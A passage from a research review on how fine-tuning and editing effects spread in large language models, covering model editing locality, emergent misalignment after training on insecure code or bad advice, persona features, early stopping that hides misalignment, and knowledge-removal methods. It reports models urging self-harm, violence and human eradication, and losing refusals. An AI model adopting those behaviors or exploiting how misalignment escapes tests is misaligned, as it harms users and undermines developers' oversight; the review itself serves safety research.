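Few researchers have edited models this large, partly because methods like ROME need big matrices that take a lot of computation. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, avoided these matrices by returning to fine-tuning. Earlier work had trained a model on each fact until the model memorized it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one method's success rate in an 8-billion-parameter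 Llama from 75 to almost 100 percent. The paper's own method, LocFT-BF, also updates the model on many facts at a time and usually changes just one matrix in one layer.

Researchers made 1,000 edits to Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of the edits succeeded at every size, and general ability stayed within 5 points of its starting level. Success on rephrased questions was 83 percent in the smallest model and between 65 and 79 percent in the others. This could mean edits generalize less in larger models, but the researchers had searched for the best layer to edit only in the smallest one. They then made 100,000 edits to the largest model. Nearly all succeeded, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

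These headline results don't include locality. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measured it for the same method in smaller models. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, locality was 1.9 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. That model's general ability also dropped from 62 to 42, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss after the same number of edits. It is unclear why the two papers disagree. The 72-billion-parameter result shows that a large model can absorb a huge number of edits, but those edits could still be very unspecific.

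#### Keeping the other answers in proportion

Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the poor locality to the objective of ordinary fine-tuning, which maximizes the probability of the new answer without constraining how the probabilities of the alternatives change. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60, Lyon 0.30 and Rome 0.10, and an edit should raise Rome to 0.85. Paris could fall to 0.10 and Lyon to 0.05, which keeps Paris twice as likely as Lyon. Or Paris could fall to 0.01 and Lyon to 0.14. Ordinary fine-tuning scores both results the same, although the second unintentionally makes Lyon 14 times as likely as Paris.

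Their method adds one penalty for changing the relative probabilities of the other answers and another for changing the model's predictions within the question. It stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 0.85 in the main experiments. The table compares the method with LocFT-BF after 3,000 edits, with all figures in percentages. ZsRE is a second common test, built from ordinary questions and answers.

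| Model and test | Locality, LocFT-BF | Locality, KLOD | Rephrased questions, LocFT-BF | Rephrased questions, KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 1.87 | 44.75 | 55.83 | 47.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 51.24 | 86.47 | 89.21 | 86.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CounterFact | 8.13 | 29.45 | 55.20 | 68.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ZsRE | 68.72 | 78.50 | 88.56 | 87.92 |

A different training goal improved locality by 10 to 43 points without any change in model size. More than half of the answers to CounterFact's unrelated questions still changed. The method wasn't tested on models above 8 billion parameters in these experiments, so we don't know whether greater size would help or hurt.

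Keeping edits out of the model's main weights gives much better locality. *HoReN* (2026) stores each edit as a separate entry and uses it only when the model's activations match the entry's key. Locality stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. By contrast, AlphaEdit's locality in an 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.65 after 2,000 edits to 0.03 after 5,000. Separate storage probably explains HoReN's consistent results across sizes, since adding an entry doesn't alter the others.

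### Correcting or removing knowledge in frontier models

For ordinary corrections, a company should first consider supplying the right fact when the model needs it. Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with SCR, which looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. After a series of edits, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the new answer for 90 percent of facts with SCR and 46 percent with AlphaEdit, the best of the weight-editing methods. SCR also left the model's score on unrelated questions unchanged. Lookup slows each reply, but it should work better in larger models, as it did in tests by Hua and colleagues.

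Removing dangerous knowledge is harder, because the model must be unable to produce the information even when a user tries to get it. Lookup can't ensure this, since the old knowledge stays in the weights. Weight edits may also fail. Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could start with the new answer and then return to the old fact as it reasoned. As with recovery from steering, longer reasoning may give a model more chances to do this. Developers who expect to remove knowledge may do better to confine it during training to parts of the model they can delete.

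Mixture-of-experts designs complicate editing further because they may have no single MLP to edit. In gpt-oss-20b, the *HoReN* method had to work on an attention layer instead, and it became less successful on rephrased questions. Yang and colleagues report that their fine-tuning method also works on mixture-of-experts models.

A company that does edit weights should solve for all the edits together from the original model instead of adding each one to the last. It should also test the model on unrelated questions in prompts that mention the edited subject, and compare the full range of likely answers before and after editing.

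Some safety tests can miss severe damage from edits. Li and colleagues found that 50 ROME edits lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score on a truthfulness test from 30 to 25 percent. After 100 edits, the score was back at 30 percent, but the model could answer almost nothing on MMLU. The truthfulness test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so even a broken model can get a normal score.

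## Does narrow fine-tuning spread further in larger models

The effects of fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task have spread further in some of the largest models tested than in small ones, but the evidence for a general trend with size is mixed. Unlike forgetting, this spread adds harmful behavior that the fine-tuning examples never showed.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers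 had picked because they drew interesting behavior from the model, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

### Insecure code in thirteen models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran the broadest test of whether narrow fine-tuning spreads further in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using LoRA and about 40 training steps. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the difference in behavior between the two versions is a better measure of the insecure code's effect than the behavior of the insecure-code version alone.

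The test for spread used 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, violence and power. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In the completion by the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure version's completion, the speaker confronted the person with a gun.

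The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored, for two training runs with different random seeds. An asterisk marks statistically significant misalignment. "Base" models have had no training as assistants.

| Model | Total parameters | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
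| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
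| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also became misaligned, with a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

### What the correlation rests on

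The trend for insecure code comes mostly from the four largest models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between size and the average gap in the table is only about 0.3, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Two of the four largest are versions of the same DeepSeek model. A third is GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, so the researchers used an outside estimate of 200 billion. They also report a gap for GPT-4o of 13.4 points out of 100 on what appears to be the same test, which would be 1.34 on the scale used here.

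The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters is fragile too. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.99 in its first run and just missed the 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). A slightly larger gap would have classed it as consistently misaligned and lowered the threshold to 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as any model in the study, missed the cutoff by much more in one run.

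Size here means total parameters. Ranking the models by width would change the order, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama models are wider than DeepSeek's V3 models. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about crowding.

Training every model for the same number of steps could also exaggerate the trend. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8, so most of its training came after it had nearly mastered the task. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B had learned only 87 percent by step 28. If misalignment mainly develops after a model has learned the task, models that learn faster will look more susceptible. The same LoRA rank (which sets how many weights the method adds) may also suit some model sizes better than others.

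The higher correlation for medical advice is harder to interpret as spread. Reckless advice about patients is close to the benchmark's questions about harm, and all 12 models, including the 4-billion-parameter one, scored worse after fine-tuning on it. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how thoroughly each model learned to give reckless advice.

Training on insecure code also affected other behavior in small models. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it significantly reduced truthfulness in both 8-billion-parameter Llama models in at least one run, though their scores on the 240 sentences had hardly changed. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that writing insecure code without saying so is closer to dishonesty than to violence, and that the most closely related behaviors change first.

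### Trends in other studies

Other researchers have variously found that misalignment increases, decreases or stays the same as models get larger. Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and according to Schreiber and Goldstein, the larger ones were less misaligned. The result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

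James Chua and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning spread further in a larger Qwen3 model than in a smaller one. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B. But training on insecure code caused no emergent misalignment even in Qwen3-32B, so whether a size difference appears can depend on the training data.

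Better training data can also produce strong effects in small models. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice instead of code and found emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, and 99 percent of its answers were coherent. Larger models could still be more prone to emergent misalignment.

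Domingues and colleagues made the most controlled comparison below 100 billion parameters. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested eight kinds of harmful behavior, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterward. A rise from 10 to 28 percent gives a shift of 0.2, because it uses up a fifth of the room for getting worse.

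| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |

The shift was nearly the same in both sizes of Gemma 3 and slightly smaller in the larger Qwen3. The largest and smallest shifts were both in mid-sized models, and both may have causes other than size. Ministral, which had the largest shift, also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8, which had the smallest, has an unusual design in which LoRA left much of the network untouched.

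This study used one learning rate for all models and trained each combination once. A shared learning rate can create or hide a size trend, as it probably did in the studies of forgetting. The study also tested no models in the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The clearest trend within a single model family comes from self-distillation, a different kind of training in which a model answers a request with an extra hint in the prompt, then trains to give the same answer without the hint. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this many times on 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused. The hint could be as harmless as the word "Excellent". In one version of the experiment, Qwen3 14B's compliance with a separate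 set of unsafe requests rose from 31 percent to 97 percent.

In tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the loss of refusals after training on harmful requests got worse with size. This is better evidence of a size effect than a comparison across model families, but the pattern may not hold when training on code leads a model to give violent answers.

### Equal learning, equal spread?

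A narrow behavior may spread further in a larger model simply because the model learns more of it from the same examples. To rule this out, we need to measure how much the behavior spreads at each level of learning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For example, they fine-tuned each model on unsafe medical advice with many training settings, then counted unsafe answers about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs.

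The two rates were closely related across models and settings:

Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and *q* is the share on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope *β* measures how strongly the behavior spreads. With invented values of *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50 percent of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31 percent of the time. If it gave unsafe medical answers 84 percent of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice about 54 percent of the time.

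For medicine and home repairs, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a single line explained 97 percent of the variation across all five models. If the same line held at every size, a behavior would spread further in larger models only when they learned it more thoroughly. But the study covers a narrow range of sizes, and the slope sometimes differs between models. When models were trained on unsafe sports advice and tested on medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

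They also measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, and found that it spread almost completely. A model trained to flatter users who asked legal questions flattered users about as often on other subjects. Whether a behavior spreads may therefore depend more on the behavior than on the model. The same seems true of steering.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

If misalignment develops late in fine-tuning, a developer can avoid it by stopping sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of their models throughout training and looked for the latest one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, this version had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. Five of the seven had learned at least 90 percent, and the other two 75 and 87 percent.

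OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide versions of a model saved partway through training, so the test on GPT-4o used a learning rate of 3 percent of the default. The lower rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

Early stopping didn't work nearly as well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after only 39 percent of the learning on average, and no model could complete 90 percent without becoming misaligned. Mukherjee and colleagues got a similar result with advice, where shorter training reduced spread mainly by reducing what the model learned about the training subject. Changing the learning rate or penalizing large weights also mostly moved models along the same tradeoff between learning and spread.

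Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. None of the schedules gave clearly better behavior at the same or lower training loss. Early stopping therefore seems most useful when the training task is far from the harmful behavior, as insecure code is from violence. A model that learns to give dangerous advice on one subject has already learned much of what it needs to give dangerous advice on another.

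A version that passes the test may also have hidden misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, such as an instruction to be evil. Under that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45 percent of the time, closer to the secure version's 36 percent than to the fully trained version's 74 percent. But under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 27 percent for its secure version and 52 to 53 percent for its fully trained version. Early stopping seems to have hidden much of the misalignment in Qwen3-235B without preventing it.

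### A persona as the shared cause

To explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model violent, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code would strengthen a malicious character, because such a character might well write insecure code, and this would also make the character's other behaviors more likely.

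"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with each one. The most effective feature was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

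Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one after fine-tuning on wrong answers. In related experiments with reasoning models, some of the written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

The broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anna Soligo's team found that training reaches general misalignment more efficiently and stably than misalignment confined to one subject. This is likely because a model that is misaligned only on medicine must learn both to give bad medical advice and to avoid giving bad advice on other subjects. Training examples that are all about medicine don't reward the second behavior.

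In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant, which influences its behavior even when a prompt gives it another role. They fine-tuned two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four behaviors, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, each under 15 system prompts. A behavior spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt produced activations closer to those of the default assistant. The correlation between distance from the default assistant and how narrow the behavior stayed was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger. If a shared default character explains this pattern, such a character is not unique to very large models.

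#### Limits of the persona explanation

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment depends more on the training data than the idea of one evil persona suggests. They fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead told the models to act evil, harmfulness did not vary consistently with distance.

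They also found that fine-tuning on different data can produce different internal changes. In one Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3 percent.

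These results are evidence against a single evil persona that every harmful dataset activates, but they don't rule out several personas. Wang and colleagues found ten entries that controlled misalignment, many of them related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

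The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote their examples from ordinary advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content. Misalignment was about half as common with the code format. Small models trained on insecure code may therefore look safe partly because most tests use ordinary questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is brittle and sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

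### Creating links through documents

The experiment with Ducky, the rubber duck who discourages friendships, shows one way a model could acquire such a character. Hahm and colleagues call the link between Ducky's two traits a behavioral coupling, and they found that it is quite specific. When they trained a model that had read about Ducky to explain science like a different character or a teacher, it discouraged friendships in at most 4 percent of replies. A general loss of good behavior after fine-tuning therefore can't explain the much higher rates that followed training on Ducky's own style.

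Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. No document connected whisky with rubber ducks, but after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of replies to questions designed to test for it. The rates for two other invented chains were 71 and 100 percent.

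Prompting revealed the coupling without fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues told the model to explain science like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45 percent of replies. Without the documents, the model never did this when given the same instruction.

The experiments don't test the effect of size. They used Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, which differ in developer and design as well as size, and the chains were tested only on the Qwen model. Larger models might form these links from fewer documents, because they generally learn more from rare examples. But they might also be better at remembering that a trait belongs to one fictional character. Repeating the experiment on different sizes of one model family, with fewer and fewer documents about each character, would help distinguish these possibilities.

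### Does sharing grow while crowding shrinks?

Larger models may keep unrelated tasks more separate while spreading related behaviors more widely. In the OLMo experiments, ordinary text disturbed an invented task less in larger models, which fits the idea that unrelated tasks become more separate. Results from the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models fit the idea that related behaviors spread more widely. But no study has measured both kinds of entanglement in the same models, so the two trends could come from differences in the models or the training.

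Comparing models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code helps to separate the causes. Both models get similar amounts of training in writing code, so if the damage came only from updates that disturb unrelated features at random, both should be damaged about equally. The extra misalignment in the insecure-code model must come from what insecure code has in common with other harmful behavior. This suggests shared representation, though crowding could contribute if the directions for insecure code and general harmfulness happen to overlap.

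There is fairly good evidence that shared representation persists in large models. GPT-4o has a feature that controls many kinds of misbehavior, and the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code spread most strongly in a model with 671 billion parameters. It is much less certain whether sharing grows with size. Small models also show strong emergent misalignment after training on harmful advice, and Domingues and colleagues found no trend with size up to 70 billion parameters.

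The apparent trend could also arise because larger models learn the fine-tuning task better, even if they share no more between behaviors. The most useful next experiment would therefore extend Mukherjee and colleagues' method to one model family with sizes from about 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. A steeper slope in the larger models would be good evidence that they do share more.

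### Fine-tuning frontier models

A company should not assume that a dataset is safe for a frontier model just because fine-tuning a small model on it caused no side effects. Results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on insecure code would have given little warning of the effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. The largest model in these studies has 671 billion parameters, and some current models are larger, so final tests should use the model the company intends to release. Small models are still useful for finding dangerous datasets, especially with training settings that produce a strong effect.

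The company should also train a control version on harmless answers to the same prompts. Without one, it can't tell whether the content of the data or fine-tuning itself caused a change. A single average score isn't enough, because it can hide a large shift in one area. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B shifted by only 0.08 on average but by 0.43 in deception. Some test questions should resemble the training data in subject and format, since those are likely to produce the worst answers.

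Saving and testing several versions during training takes little work compared with repairing a released model. When the task itself is close to the harmful behavior, removing bad examples protects better than stopping early. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o when a quarter of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent was wrong, a level at which behavioral tests detected nothing, so monitoring such features could provide an early warning.

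Misalignment can be quick to repair once a developer knows about it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on roughly 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some fixes only confine misalignment to certain contexts. Developers should therefore test a repaired model with hostile system prompts and prompts that resemble the original harmful data, as well as ordinary questions.

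Couplings are harder to test for, because a model may show no sign of them until someone trains or prompts it in a particular way. Before letting customers fine-tune a frontier model, a company could train copies on a range of harmless styles and roles and check whether other behaviors appear. Hahm and colleagues prevented a coupled behavior by training the model to unlearn it first, but that works only if the developer already knows which behavior to remove.

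## Can training keep behaviors apart as models grow

Most of the models discussed so far came from ordinary training, which rewards accurate prediction but doesn't reward keeping behaviors apart. If different training makes a model of the same size more separable, size alone doesn't determine how entangled it is. A toy network already showed this, since changing only its weight decay switched it between weak and strong superposition. Researchers have used several methods to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters to be separable. These methods work to some extent, but there is little evidence that they work better in larger models.

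### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

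To measure separation, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest components that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

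The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so most lead outside the circuit, presumably to other computations. Circuits in sparse models are simpler, but they can still share parts.

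Wider models had a better tradeoff between accurate prediction and small circuits. When the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, widening the model made predictions more accurate and circuits smaller. This fits the crowding explanation, because a wider model has more room and the training favors using that room to separate behaviors.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still calls this a challenge. Later work has examined small sparse models more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of these models' nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

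The circuits may also not reflect how the model normally does a task. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, usually found smaller circuits in sparse models too. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 components and was right more than 95 percent of the time, while a sensible task with pronouns needed about 10. The 16-fold difference therefore shows only how small a working circuit the search can assemble.

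### Does extra room help by itself?

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained five-layer models on children's stories, and in their main model only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward network could be active at once. To test whether neurons had clear roles, they had another language model describe what activated each neuron, then use the description to predict whether new passages would activate it, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

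| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, similar loss to the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Under ordinary training, using 32 times as many neurons raised the score by only 10 points. Limiting the neurons' activity raised it by another 20 points, but the resulting sparse model predicted text only about as well as an ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons. Ordinary training apparently used most of the extra capacity to predict text better rather than to give neurons separate roles.

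The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. Both layers were learning the same function, so the mixing came from compressing that function into the dense layer, not from the task. The residual stream had 256 dimensions in every model, so the experiment doesn't test crowding there. As with sparse probing, clearer neurons don't prove that the underlying features overlap less.

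### Routing knowledge to parameters that developers can remove

Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which data, so that a developer can later remove what some of those parameters learned. In an early test, *Gradient Routing* (2024) routed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After those neurons were removed and the model had some retraining on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on a test set about dangerous biology and 0.032 higher on general text.

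Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the knowledge they may want to remove. When the model trains on text labeled as containing that knowledge, all parameters take part in the prediction but only the reserved ones change. On text labeled as safe, they switch off the reserved parameters, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

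The unlabeled text matters because no developer can label everything correctly. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject tends to change them more than the rest of the model, an effect called absorption. Some knowledge still reaches the other parameters, and the researchers measured this as

leakage = *T* / *U*

where *U* is the amount of target text without labels. *T* is the amount of target text that would make an ordinary model equally good at the subject.

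In one test, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled, and then removed the model's Spanish. Afterward, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7 percent, which is 965,000 as a share of the 144 million unlabeled tokens. If the researchers had instead deleted the labeled Spanish text before training, the leakage would have been 100 percent by definition.

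#### Does leakage fall as models grow?

Leakage fell as the models grew in these experiments, regardless of how much of the Spanish text was unlabeled. But the models had only 8 to 64 million parameters. The larger ones also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than one kind of advice is from another.

The measure may understate leakage, because removing parameters can make a model give Spanish words very low probabilities even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main tests but not when they compared model sizes.

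*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on much larger models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a main feed-forward network and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text about virology runs through the main network and the virology module. The module learns from every virology text, while the shared parameters learn from only some of them. Leaving out a module when the model runs removes most of the knowledge specific to that subject.

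Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 on virology means the ordinary model predicted virology texts equally well after 60 percent of its training. Lower scores on a removed subject therefore mean more complete removal.

Removal became more complete as the models grew, but this doesn't show that leakage fell, because models that had never seen the removed subjects, and so had nothing to leak, followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language skills, which help with every subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to each one. Removing a subject would then hurt a larger model's performance on that subject more, even if its knowledge were no better separated.

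The comparison of sizes also used fully labeled data, and the researchers tested missing labels only at 800 million parameters. With half the labels missing, their method scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained after deleting only the labeled texts. Absorption therefore seems to work in a model more than ten times as large as those in the Spanish test, but how leakage changes above 64 million parameters is unknown.

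#### Costs and limits of routing

Routing reduces training efficiency much less than weight sparsity does. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, its general performance fell as much as if it had been trained with about 5 percent less computation. Undoing the removal took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. In the larger study, the modular models used no more training computation than an ordinary model and did nearly as well on general text.

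But routing requires labels, and behaviors are harder to label than subjects. A developer can collect papers on virology, but flattery can appear in a conversation about anything. Roland and colleagues also warn that a capability may be impossible to separate by any method if it overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep. Both studies measured how well models predicted text, so neither shows whether routing would let a developer change one behavior without affecting another. The effect of later training as an assistant is also unknown.

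### Models that answer through named concepts

The company Guide Labs builds named concepts into its models. In a post about its own product, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), it says that its larger models separate concepts more cleanly. Its staff members Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the details in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). No outside group appears to have tested the claim.

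The company labeled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model scores possible words, a concept module splits the activation vector *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a sum of directions for the labeled concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the module detects that concept. The second, *u*, is the same kind of sum for about three times as many unlabeled concepts learned during training, and *ε* is the remainder. The word scores depend linearly on this vector, so the company can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each word's score.

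Training also penalizes covariance between *k* and *u* through a term the company calls the independence loss. In small models, this loss fell as training computation increased, and the decrease depended mostly on the number of parameters. The claim about cleaner separation is based on this result.

But the independence loss is a poor measure of behavioral entanglement. It compares the labeled concepts as a group with the unlabeled ones, so if warmth and agreement were both labeled concepts with nearly the same direction, the loss wouldn't detect it. The library also doesn't grow as the models get wider, which favors large models just as a fixed vocabulary of tokens does.

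Naming concepts does not eliminate crowding either. The company's main model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, and models of that size are typically about 4,000 dimensions wide, far too few for 33,000 concept directions to all be at right angles to each other. Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction, but this made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely. The researchers had to change the method so that it affected only words the concept had promoted.

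#### How the trend held up at 8 billion parameters

The table compares the independence loss of Steerling-8B with two predictions from smaller models. Lower numbers mean better separation.

| Prediction or training stage | Independence loss |
|---|---|
| Predicted from total computation | 2.16 |
| Predicted from parameters and training tokens | 0.62 |
| Measured after the main training | 1.91 |
| Measured after a further stage to fix weaknesses | 1.55 |
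| Measured after training to follow instructions | 2.86 |

Guide Labs reports in its post that separation was better than predicted. This is true of the first prediction, but the measured loss was two and a half times as high as the second, which came from a formula that fit the small models better.

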